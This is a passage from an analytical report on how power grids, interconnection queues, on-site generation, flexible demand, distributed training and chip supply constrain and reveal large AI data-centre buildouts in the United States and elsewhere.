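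Capacity prices do little to discourage AI companies, though households feel them much more. At $325, the single campus would pay roughly $166 million a year, less than half a percent of the $38 billion it costs to build.

PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres (FERC, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). Data centres could add 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). Supply has meanwhile shrunk, because owners have retired about 15 GW of generation since 2022 (National Law Review, *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers*, 2026). When PJM reopened its queue for generators, 811 proposed projects totalling 220 GW applied (ENR, *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*).

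In response, PJM asked FERC at the start of August to approve an extra "backstop" auction to pay for new capacity. PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026) also describes a policy called "connect and manage", under which every large load could connect, but those that hadn't brought enough supply of their own might have to cut their demand before anyone else did. A completed, connected campus could then be unable to run at full power during a heatwave.

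### Enough transmission to the site

A region with spare generating capacity may still be unable to deliver 1.4 GW to one substation. Every line and transformer overheats above a certain current, and electricity spreads over all available paths instead of following a chosen one. Planners also have to allow for the failure of any one line, because its current would immediately shift to the others. The usable capacity of a network is therefore well below the combined capacity of its lines.

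When a new load would exceed these limits, the utility has to reinforce the network, sometimes far from the site. In comments to FERC, the electricity supplier Buckeye put transmission investment at about $12 billion for roughly 10 GW of growth, mostly from data centres, in the part of PJM that includes northern Virginia. At that rate, the single campus would need $1.7 billion of new transmission. AES Ohio forecasts 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its present peak.

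Utilities have quicker ways to add capacity than building lines. They can fit existing towers with wires that carry more current, install devices that steer power away from crowded lines, or raise a line's limit when the weather is cool. Trade groups that promote these methods told FERC that these upgrades often take one to three years. FERC now wants PJM to consider them in every study for a large load, and to explain why when it chooses conventional upgrades instead.

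### From request to switch-on

In PJM, a data centre usually applies for a connection to its local utility, which has its own procedures, and PJM then checks the effect on the wider network. In Texas, ERCOT has begun to study projects of 75 MW or more as a group. The steps are much the same in both places, but the time they take varies widely.

| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer states a location, a demand in megawatts and a start date, and pays a fee or deposit | Weeks |
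| Study | Engineers simulate the network with the new load and list the upgrades it needs | 60 to 90 days is FERC's target, but Texas's first batch will take over a year |
| Agreement | The customer accepts the cost and timetable and puts up money as security | Months |
| Upgrades | The utility orders equipment and builds substations and lines | One to three years for quick fixes, and often five to ten for a major new line |
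| Energising | Engineers test the connection, and the customer raises its demand in stages | Weeks for tests, years to reach full load |

The study begins with a computer model of the network at peak demand. Engineers add the new load, remove one line or transformer at a time, and look for overloads and low voltages. They also check how the network would behave in the seconds after a fault. For data centres they may need a finer simulation, an electromagnetic transient study, which tracks the electrical waveform over fractions of a second. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, charges $10,000 to apply and takes a $100,000 deposit, plus another $200,000 if a project needs the finer study.

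If another data centre applies to connect nearby, the assumptions behind the first data centre's grid-connection study may no longer hold, and its results may be out of date before the developer can act on them. An ERCOT vice president called this a "study doom loop" in KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). ERCOT had designed its process for 40 to 50 projects at a time but received 225 new requests in 2025.

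Studying projects in batches breaks the loop, since every project in a batch shares the same assumptions, but it makes developers wait for a fixed schedule. Texas regulators approved the first batch, Batch Zero, on 18 June 2026. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) says that Batch Zero's final transmission plan is due in autumn 2027 and applications to the next batch in summer 2027. ERCOT has since delayed this timetable. Companies now build large sites in under two years, so a developer could wait almost as long as construction takes to learn which upgrades it needs. Large transformers can then take another two or three years to arrive, unless the utility ordered them in advance.

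Before a site enters service, the utility should compare the finished site with the model it studied. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid. Its *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) recommends testing at full load and at no load, and raising and lowering the voltage by 10%, with the computers installed and running.

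### Why queues count the same project several times

ERCOT's queue of large loads stood at about 226 GW in December 2025. By June 2026 it had passed 438 GW, nearly 89% of it from data centres, and by August it had reached an estimated 474 GW, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). ERCOT's record demand is 85.5 GW. If data centres still made up 89% of the queue in August, they accounted for about 420 GW in Texas alone, three and a half times what the IEA expects the world to add by the end of the decade.

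Much of this is duplication. A developer who wants one campus may apply at several sites and build wherever it gets power first, so five 1 GW applications can represent a single project. Some applicants are speculators who hope to sell a place in the queue along with a piece of land. Until the recent reforms, a company could join the queue by filling in a form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). Applicants also request the power a site will need when complete, although many data centres draw far less for their first few years.

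Little of the queue was firm early in 2026. According to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*, ERCOT had received no studies to review for more than half of the 233 GW then on the list, and only about 7.5 GW had connected. Yet official forecasts still include the requests. In April, ERCOT's preliminary forecast put peak demand in 2032 at 368 GW, over four times the record, a figure ERCOT considers wrong. Building for that peak would waste a great deal of money, but a planner who ignores the queue may build too little, because some of the projects are real.

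Texas has tried to shorten the queue with Senate Bill 6, which requires large customers to pay a $100,000 fee and disclose duplicate requests. The fee might deter small speculators, but it is trivial for a company planning a gigawatt campus. Disclosure should help more, although a developer with applications in Texas, Ohio and Virginia could still be counted in more than one operator's forecast. FERC has suggested that PJM adopt a similar disclosure rule and require financial commitments that grow as a project moves through its study.

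In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the Texas queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero as a result. Projects that don't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Abbott wanted to find out which projects were real, but the audit could also give the state an unusually full list of who plans to build large computing sites.

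### Stable operation after connection

A sudden loss of demand can be as dangerous to the grid as the loss of a power station. Generators briefly keep producing the same amount of power after demand drops, so voltage and frequency rise, and equipment elsewhere may disconnect to avoid damage.

Data centres are prone to disconnecting from the grid suddenly because of how they protect their computers. When the voltage dips, batteries take over within milliseconds. Some systems count the dips, and after several in quick succession they move the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. One typical site doing this is harmless to the grid, but in July 2024 a faulty line in northern Virginia caused a series of dips, and data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected together. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) starts its timeline of NERC's response with that event. *NERC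 Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) cites several incidents in 2024 and 2025 in which more than a gigawatt reportedly disconnected at once. A single gigawatt campus could take nearly that much load off the grid by itself.

Training also makes a site's power use swing, because the chips in a large run calculate in step, then pause together to exchange results. The GPUs in the single campus draw up to 575 MW. If that fell by half at each pause, the site's demand would swing by almost 290 MW, perhaps every few seconds. SPP limits large loads to a change of 20 MW per minute, so the same swing would have to take about 14 minutes. Swings that match a natural oscillation of the grid can grow. NERC's president has cited events in Virginia and Texas in which data centres "responded to, and amplified, grid instability", according to POWER Magazine's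 *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. Batteries or filler calculations can smooth the swings, which are also a clue that a site is training a model.

Grid operators have had trouble preparing for either problem because they lack good models of the sites. NERC examined 33.3 GW of data-centre load already in operation and found that modelling tools could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance (SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*).

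NERC issued a first set of recommendations in September 2025 and a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, in May 2026. The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including better models, fault recorders at data centres and direct lines of communication with their operators. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. On 16 July FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards, along with rules for registering the data centres themselves, by the end of 2026. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC had a proposal before FERC in November.

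NERC narrowed the proposal during drafting. In the spring it planned to register computing sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts (kV), but the version that passed its final ballot in October starts at 50 MW and 100 kV (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The higher thresholds are defensible for stability because a small site can do less harm, but forty small sites close enough together to be exposed to the same voltage dip can do as much harm as one large site if they all respond to it in the same way.

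### The rules now changing

Some developers try to avoid the wait for transmission by building beside a power station, which is called co-location. PJM's rules were unclear about what such a site should pay for the grid, which it still relied on when the power station stopped. On 18 December 2025 FERC found those rules unjust and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service. A co-located customer can reserve a fixed amount of firm or interruptible grid power, smaller than its full demand. It can also take temporary interruptible service while the utility completes the upgrades for a full connection.

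FERC extended its demands on 18 June 2026, ordering all six operators it regulates to justify or change their rules on how they study large loads, who pays for upgrades, co-location, service for customers willing to reduce their demand, and how they study new power stations near large loads. For PJM it suggested defining a large load as a new site with a peak of 50 MW or more, connected above 69 kV. It had already approved SPP's reforms, which include an interruptible service that a data centre can use for up to seven years while it waits for firm supply.

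*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that the major operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large loads and new power stations together in a one-year review. Combining them makes sense because a power station near a data centre can remove the need for a new line. But a year is about four times the 90 days that FERC considered reasonable for studying a load, and FERC will have to decide whether a better study is worth the longer wait.

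Texas makes its own rules for connecting large loads. Besides requiring them to pay the fee and disclose duplicate requests, state law requires them to cut their demand in grid emergencies (Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers*). Under Batch Zero, a customer can also get connected by agreeing to let ERCOT reduce its supply when local lines are full.

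Data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the Irish grid operator had by then effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the Irish regulator allowed new connections again for data centres that provide generation or storage to match their demand, a stricter rule than any that FERC has proposed. Generation limits data centres much less in China, where chip supply is a stronger constraint. China added roughly 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, most of it solar and wind, while the United States added about 50 GW. State-owned companies build China's long-distance lines, and the government steers data centres towards western provinces with spare power.

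### Who pays

Households can end up paying for transmission that AI companies need, as critics of data centres say, but those companies can also help pay for the transmission everyone uses, as the industry says.

Most data centres in PJM are retail customers of a local utility. When the utility builds a local upgrade for one of them, the cost goes into a charge that all customers in its zone share according to their demand at peak. Suppose a zone has a peak of 10 GW and a network that costs $1 billion a year, and the single campus adds 1.4 GW, or 14%. Everyone else's charges fall if the campus's upgrades add less than $140 million a year, because the campus also takes on a share of the existing costs, and rise if the upgrades add more. If the upgrades cost the $1.7 billion estimated above and a tenth of that is charged each year, they add $170 million a year and other customers pay about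 3% more.

The larger danger is that the utility builds the upgrades but the campus is never built. Existing customers would then pay 17% more in this example. Several groups of consumer-owned utilities raised this risk with FERC, and it explains why FERC wants developers to sign agreements that make them responsible for the cost of their upgrades. It also means that inflated queues can raise bills for people who live far from any data centre.

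Generation works differently because PJM's auction sets one price for everyone. A data centre that pays its own bill in full still raises other customers' bills if its demand pushes up that price. Data centres account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, according to PJM's independent market monitor (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Half would be about $32 billion, or roughly $120 a year for each of PJM's 67 million residents. Households won't pay all of that, because businesses bear part of it and some suppliers own power stations or bought their capacity under long contracts.

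The IEA, however, has found no clear relationship so far between data centres and household bills. Fuel prices, storms and the replacement of old equipment also affect bills, and a large new customer can lower them in a region with spare capacity. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, adds that demand from data centres encourages investment in new generation. This is all consistent with the market monitor's findings, because an effect can be large in PJM, where capacity is short, and still be hard to detect in a comparison that includes regions with plenty. Other regions will probably see effects more like PJM's if they run out of spare capacity.

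In March 2026 President Trump issued a proclamation on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data-centre developers have committed to shield households from higher electricity prices. Developers can keep that promise for transmission by paying for their own upgrades. To keep it for generation, they would have to add new supply roughly equal to their demand, because otherwise they would still compete with households for existing power. In January the governors of PJM's 13 states made a similar proposal, asking PJM to charge the cost of the backstop auction to suppliers whose new data centres had neither obtained new capacity nor agreed to reduce their demand. States control retail rates, so what households pay will depend largely on how each state divides the costs among customers.

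### What grid operators know about each customer

A utility learns from a connection request where a site will be, how much power the developer wants and when, often before construction starts. While studying the request, the utility may also learn how demand will grow from year to year, how much of it is for computing rather than cooling, and what generation will be on site. After connection, the meter records how much power the site actually draws. SPP requires large loads to send this data in real time, and FERC is concerned that PJM's rules don't require the same.

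Utilities do not need to know which chips a site contains, so they cannot convert its gigawatts into computing capacity. They may not know the tenant either, because the applicant is often a developer or landlord. Even the Texas audit concerns project owners, who may not be the companies that use the computers.

In its May alert, NERC recommended that grid planners find out what percentage of each site's workload will be AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing. It also recommended a fresh review when a site changes to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. NERC wants to understand how the load behaves, but a government could use the same answers to identify likely training sites. However, the answers would come from the customer, and a landlord might not know what its tenants run. An AI regulator also would not automatically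 have access to them, because NERC protects confidential information and reports companies' responses to FERC in anonymous form.

The single campus would appear in all of these records. Whether a grid operator singles out one of the scattered sites, with 35 MW of facility power, depends on which rule applies.

| Rule | Where it starts | Would it cover one scattered site? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC registration, spring 2026 draft | 20 MW, at 60 kV or above | Yes, at a high enough voltage |
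| NERC standards, October 2026 ballot | 50 MW, at 100 kV or above | No |
| FERC's suggested definition for PJM | 50 MW, above 69 kV | No |
| SPP's large-load process | 10 MW at 69 kV or below, 50 MW above that | Only at the lower voltages |
| ERCOT's batch study | 75 MW | No |

Each scattered site would still be an ordinary customer of its local utility, but the utility's records wouldn't link the site to the other 39 or show that one company rented them all. The foreign rental is even smaller, at 14 MW, and outside American jurisdiction. Its local utility would know the owner's name and how much power the site used, but would have no reason to ask whether the tenant was headquartered in China.

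## On-site power, flexible demand and computing across many sites

A developer who can't wait for a full grid connection can generate power on site, accept a connection that the grid operator may cut back at times, or divide the computing among smaller sites that already have power. The Dutch bank Rabobank estimates that a grid connection in the United States takes 36 to 84 months and building a data centre takes 12 to 24 months, so any of these options can save years.

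### On-site power

The industry calls on-site power "behind the meter" because it reaches the computers without passing through the utility's meter. *Bypassing the Grid*, published in February 2026 by Cleanview, a company that tracks American energy projects, counted 46 data centres that planned to build 56 GW of it. The mid-2026 edition raised the totals to 59 sites and about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned data-centre capacity in the United States.

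Only 2.0 GW of this was in operation, across four projects, with three quarters of it at Colossus 1 and 2. Another 1.1 GW was under construction, 32.5 GW had permits and 53.3 GW was only announced or in early planning. Thomas also gives a figure of 7.8 GW under construction, which includes sites where work has started on the data centre but not on its power plant. He expects about 3 GW to be running at the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later.

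Almost all of the equipment runs on natural gas. Combined-cycle plants are the most efficient. In these, a heavy-duty gas turbine drives one generator, and its exhaust heat makes steam to drive another. Smaller turbines derived from jet engines are less efficient but can be delivered sooner. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns petrol, and fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction without burning it. The table combines Rabobank's delivery times, capital costs from S&P Global (2026) and figures from individual orders, most of them reported in Thomas.

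| Source | Delivery | Capital cost per kilowatt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 3 to 7 years | $2,293 | Turbine factories have sold most of their output into the 2030s |
| Jet-derived turbines | Over a year for one large order | About $1,030 for the turbine alone | Higher fuel use |
| Gas engines | 8 to 19 months for a 2 GW order | About $2,000 installed, if Anthropic's generators are engines | A gigawatt takes hundreds of units |
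| Fuel cells | 90 days | About $2,900, if a $2.65 billion order is for 900 MW | The leading maker produces 1 GW a year |
| Ten-hour batteries | Under a year for 324 MW of batteries at Colossus | $2,103 | They store power but don't generate it |
| Solar | 500 MW of renewables due by 2028 at one Stargate site | $1,118 | Steady supply takes over four times the capacity |
| New nuclear | About 2030 at the earliest | Over $13,000 | Licensing and construction |

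The solar figure understates the cost of powering a site that also runs at night. S&P Global calculates that a 627 MW data centre would need 2,705 MW of panels, because panels average 28.4% of their maximum output and a battery loses a fifth of the energy that passes through it. The panels would cost $3.0 billion. A battery that could power the whole site for ten hours would add $1.3 billion and still might not last through a winter night. A gas plant of the right size would cost $1.4 billion before fuel. The nuclear figure comes from the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which cost more than $30 billion for 2.2 GW.

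Demand for the largest turbines far exceeds what their makers can deliver soon. GE Vernova, one of three companies that together control about 80% of that market, had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). By December its chief executive expected at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, which would effectively sell the company out through 2032 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, 2026). It plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030, but data centres are only some of its customers. Only one of the projects that Thomas reviewed has plans for heavy-duty turbines on site.

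Other companies buy whatever turbines they can get. Crusoe, the builder of Stargate Abilene, ordered 29 from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026) reports that SpaceX is casting its own turbine blades, which Elon Musk says could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner.

In late September, Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over another company's place in the queue for up to 1.7 GW of Caterpillar gas generators, including their installation. The Texas supplier OnePWR Solutions had ordered the generators about two years earlier and needed more financing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Neither company has confirmed the deal, but OnePWR's bank, Piper Sandler, has announced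 a $3.4 billion sale by its client to "a frontier AI lab". The generators could supply the single campus's 1.4 GW of facility power with 300 MW to spare.

An off-grid site needs that kind of spare capacity because it has no outside supply to draw on when a generator fails. Many small units are better for this than one large one. Developers also add batteries because even fast engines take about seven seconds to reach full output, too slow for the power swings of a training run.

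On-site power costs more than grid power, but AI companies can afford it. Rabobank puts on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. If the single campus draws 70% of its capacity on average, it uses 8.6 TWh a year, and on-site power costs an extra $40 million to $650 million a year. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt per year, so one extra month of revenue would exceed a year of the extra power cost, even at the top of the range.

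Permits and pipelines are harder to get. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline to Project Jupiter, a Stargate site with 2.45 GW of planned on-site power. The cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant in New Jersey, which it needs for seven of the nine batches of computing it owes Microsoft from that site (Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*).

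### What utilities miss

A site that never connects to the grid has no connection request and no utility meter. Meta has designed a campus in Ohio this way, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). Partly connected sites can mislead an observer more. Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas, built for Google, should have about 1 GW of IT power. Its two grid agreements cover 525.5 MW, and a separate air-permit application covers up to 933 MW of gas generation. An observer who saw only the grid agreements and assumed a peak PUE of 1.4 would estimate 375 MW of IT power, little more than a third of the expected total.

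Texas has made such arrangements official. Under one of ERCOT's new options, a data centre with 1,000 MW of demand can connect if it agrees never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid. ERCOT learns the full demand when it studies the project, but afterwards its meter measures only the net flow between the site and the grid.

Gas plants usually need air permits, which often list the turbine models and their capacities, and the equipment is hard to hide. Powering the single campus would take 42 of the 34 MW turbines that Crusoe uses at Abilene, or 700 Caterpillar engines of 2 MW each, not counting spares. But one scattered site would need only about 18 of those engines, and the foreign rental would need seven. Either group could pass for ordinary backup equipment. Some states also publish less than others. Ohio, for example, can approve an on-site plant in 45 days with no public notice or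 hearing.

### Cutting demand on request

A data centre that can reliably cut its demand at peak times can connect before the utility has finished its upgrades. The grid operator tells the data centre how far to cut, when and for how long. Software then lowers the maximum power of each GPU, pauses less urgent jobs (a training run can resume from its last saved copy) or sends work to another site. The data centre can also keep its computers running as normal and switch to batteries or generators.

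In *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), Williams, Colangelo and colleagues tested the software method on a London cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs that drew 130 kW. For five days the cluster fine-tuned language models, trained models on several kinds of data and ran inference in batches. Britain's National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute sent 22 requests based on real events, including a lightning strike in 2019 and the surge in demand when football viewers put the kettle on. Some requests came without warning, and the controller didn't know which jobs would start or finish next.

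The cluster met all of the more than 200 power targets in these requests. It cut demand by about 30% within 40 seconds in one emergency test and by 40% in about a minute in others. It also sustained cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. The most urgent jobs ran at nearly full speed because the cuts were made to less urgent ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers limited the power of 80 H100s in Virginia for three hours while a load balancer moved some of their inference work to an identical cluster in Chicago. The average wait for the first word of an answer in Virginia rose by about 30 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. The paper's summary describes the traffic as live, but a benchmarking tool generated it.

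These results show that the method works, but only on a very small scale. The single campus has about 7,700 times the IT power of the London cluster, along with pumps and chillers that the software would have to coordinate. A campus that uses all its chips for one training run has no lower-priority jobs to pause, so a 30% cut would slow the company's most important project. Most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which makes the software.

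Norris and colleagues (2025) estimated that the existing American grid could take another 76 GW of data centres if these throttled their chips for 22 hours a year, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports. That would be enough for 54 sites like the single campus. The spare capacity comes from power stations that sit idle outside the busiest hours, but local lines may not be able to carry their output to a particular site, and ordinary growth in demand will use up some of the capacity.

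The usual objection that idle chips are too expensive seems weak, because 22 hours is only a quarter of a percent of the year. At Thomas's figures, even a complete shutdown for that long would cost $25 million to $30 million in revenue per gigawatt. AI companies already tolerate more downtime than that. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its own AI data centres, which allows almost 88 hours of outage a year.

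Contracts and rules are a bigger obstacle to flexible demand than lost computing. A developer borrowing billions of dollars wants assurance that 22 hours of reduced power won't become 200 as more data centres connect, and a landlord can't promise to cut demand unless its tenants agree. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible demand could easily free up tens of gigawatts, but they doubt many companies will adopt it soon, for commercial and regulatory reasons.

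Flexible sites also produce more information than ordinary ones. To predict the effect of a cut, the London controller recorded each GPU's power every second and built a library of the power patterns of different jobs. The grid operator needs only the site's total response, so a regulator would have to ask the data centre for the library.

### Why inference splits and training doesn't

Inference is easy to divide among sites because each answer is a separate calculation. A company can put a copy of the model at every site and send each user's question to whichever site has spare capacity. The sites exchange little more than text, and if one fails, the others can keep running.

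Training is harder to divide because most large runs are synchronous, meaning all the chips work in step. The usual way to divide such a run is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then combine their results so that all the copies stay identical. They do this more than a million times in a large run, and larger models require them to exchange more data each time.

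Thomas repeats the common view that all the chips for a training run have to be in one place. Epoch AI disagrees, and gives the example of a hypothetical 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The run would train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 100 days, with 1.1 billion tokens in each step.

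- Steps: 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million.
- Time per step: 8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds.
- Time allowed for each exchange, at 5% of the step: about 0.24 seconds.
- Data per exchange, at 16 bits per weight: 72 × 10¹² × 16 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits.
- Time needed at 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second: 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel through the fibre, or about 0.22 seconds.

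Each link therefore has to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. That is about 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion that the buildings and racks would cost.

The same method applies to the scattered sites, which could together perform 5.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. That is enough to train a model about a third as large as the one in Epoch AI's example on about a third as much data. Each step would take about 7.3 seconds, and each link would have to carry a little over 1 petabit per second. The external connections of a site's 170 racks can carry nearly 5 petabits per second, so two links would use about half of that capacity. If the ring were again 4,800 km long, the network would cost roughly $300 million, less than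 1% of the $38 billion for the computing sites. With fibre links of this capacity, the forty sites could match the campus for training as well as inference, but over an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection a single exchange would take 11 hours.

Companies can also manage with less bandwidth. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, has said that its network between AI data centres supports up to 400 terabits per second. If each link between the scattered sites had that capacity, training would take about 14% longer at worst. Methods such as DiLoCo let each site take many training steps before exchanging results with the others (Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). Exchanging results every hundred steps would cut the traffic a hundredfold, but the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same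 amount of computing.

Much of the work in training a modern model is easier to divide among sites than this calculation assumes. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks, and the developer uses their successes and failures to improve it. The attempts don't depend on one another, so small sites can run them and fetch updated weights from time to time. Small sites can also run models that generate training data for other models.

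### What companies have done so far

Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-centre buildings close to one another. In May 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart. Microsoft is designing its Fairwater sites to work together across regions. These examples involve a few large sites, which is very different from training a frontier model in forty rented buildings. Volunteers and small companies also train models over the public internet. The compute used in these projects has grown about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade.

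Developers still prefer a single campus when they can get one. Long links add points of failure, and each additional site brings another set of permits and local officials to deal with. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of up to a few gigawatts first and to link them for training runs above 10 GW.

Small sites are attractive now because some already have power. OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for existing facilities of roughly 20 to 30 MW, according to a CNBC report of 18 September 2026, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. Both companies have looked for sites in the Nordic countries and discussed American ones, and Anthropic has also looked in Britain. Using existing buildings also avoids the kind of local opposition that blocked 45 American data-centre projects in the second quarter of 2026.

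The immediate purpose is inference, which needs more capacity every year. The property company JLL expects inference to grow from 9% of data-centre capacity in 2025 to 37% in 2030, while training stays at about 13% (NDTV Profit's *AI Compute Race*). But the sites OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for are also the right size for distributed computing. A lease for an existing building may not lead to a new connection request, and a grid operator's files would not show whether the tenant was serving customers or running reinforcement learning. Dedicated fibre would be a better clue to synchronous training, since inference needs far less than a petabit per second.

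### Which could supply tens of gigawatts

On-site power is the most likely of these approaches to reach tens of gigawatts, probably in 2029 or 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast more than 40 GW by 2028, but that looks optimistic. Thomas counts 35.6 GW running, under construction or permitted, and some of it will be late or never built. The forecast also assumes that the United States will add 84 GW of data centres in 2030 alone, more than two thirds of what the IEA expects the whole world to add by the end of the decade. Goldman Sachs more cautiously estimates that on-site plants could meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data centres' electricity demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026).

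Flexible demand could in principle free up the same amount of power sooner, because the power stations already exist. But the London trial covered only 130 kW, and FERC is still considering the grid operators' proposals. To reach tens of gigawatts by 2030, grid operators would have to put a firm limit on the hours of curtailment, and AI companies would have to accept curtailment up to that limit in their leases.

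Spreading computing over many sites does not add to the power supply. Reaching 10 GW of IT power with 25 MW sites would take 400 of them, so small existing buildings will probably provide a few gigawatts at most. Larger sites could provide more. Epoch AI found 23 gas plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, but many such plants sit idle except when demand peaks. The one with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of its potential output in a year. A data centre beside it would have to cut its demand during those peaks or bring its own generators.

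## Chip supply as a limit and as a count

A campus with enough power still needs chips, and in late 2026 the few companies that make them cannot keep up with demand. The chips are easier to count, though, because the accounts of these few companies cover nearly all of the world's supply.

### From design to server

NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. Broadcom turns Google's plans into a physical layout and places the orders. All of these companies except Huawei rely on TSMC to manufacture their chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains.

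TSMC uses ASML's machines to print circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts each wafer into small rectangles called dies. Logic dies do the calculating. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and a new factory takes two to four years to build.

A logic die needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so making more HBM leaves much less memory for everything else.

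TSMC then packages the parts together. In its main method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build most of the servers. Installation takes a few weeks to three months, so a chip that starts work today was probably a blank wafer about half a year ago.

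### Which step limits output

Packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck instead. That year, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. They could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but hardly any HBM was left to buy.

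Memory is probably still the tightest step in chip supply. SK hynix said in October 2026 that it had effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029 (Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). The company expects the shortage to last through 2030 (SK hynix, 2026), and its head of HBM sales says customers want more than twice what it can supply (The Tribune's *SK hynix sells out AI memory chips through 2029*).

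Customers' behaviour supports SK hynix's claim of a memory shortage, though the company has an interest in exaggerating it while negotiating five-year contracts. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that some customers are switching from stacks of twelve memory layers to stacks of eight so that they can build more chips from the same supply of memory. They would have little reason to do this if logic dies were scarcer than memory.

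Logic wafers are also in short supply. NVIDIA's Rubin and Google's newest chips both need TSMC's 3-nanometre process, whose production lines have run at or above planned capacity since late 2025. NVIDIA and Broadcom reportedly asked for more capacity and were refused, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. In March, when doubts about sales to China stalled NVIDIA's older H200, the company moved that chip's share of TSMC capacity to Rubin.

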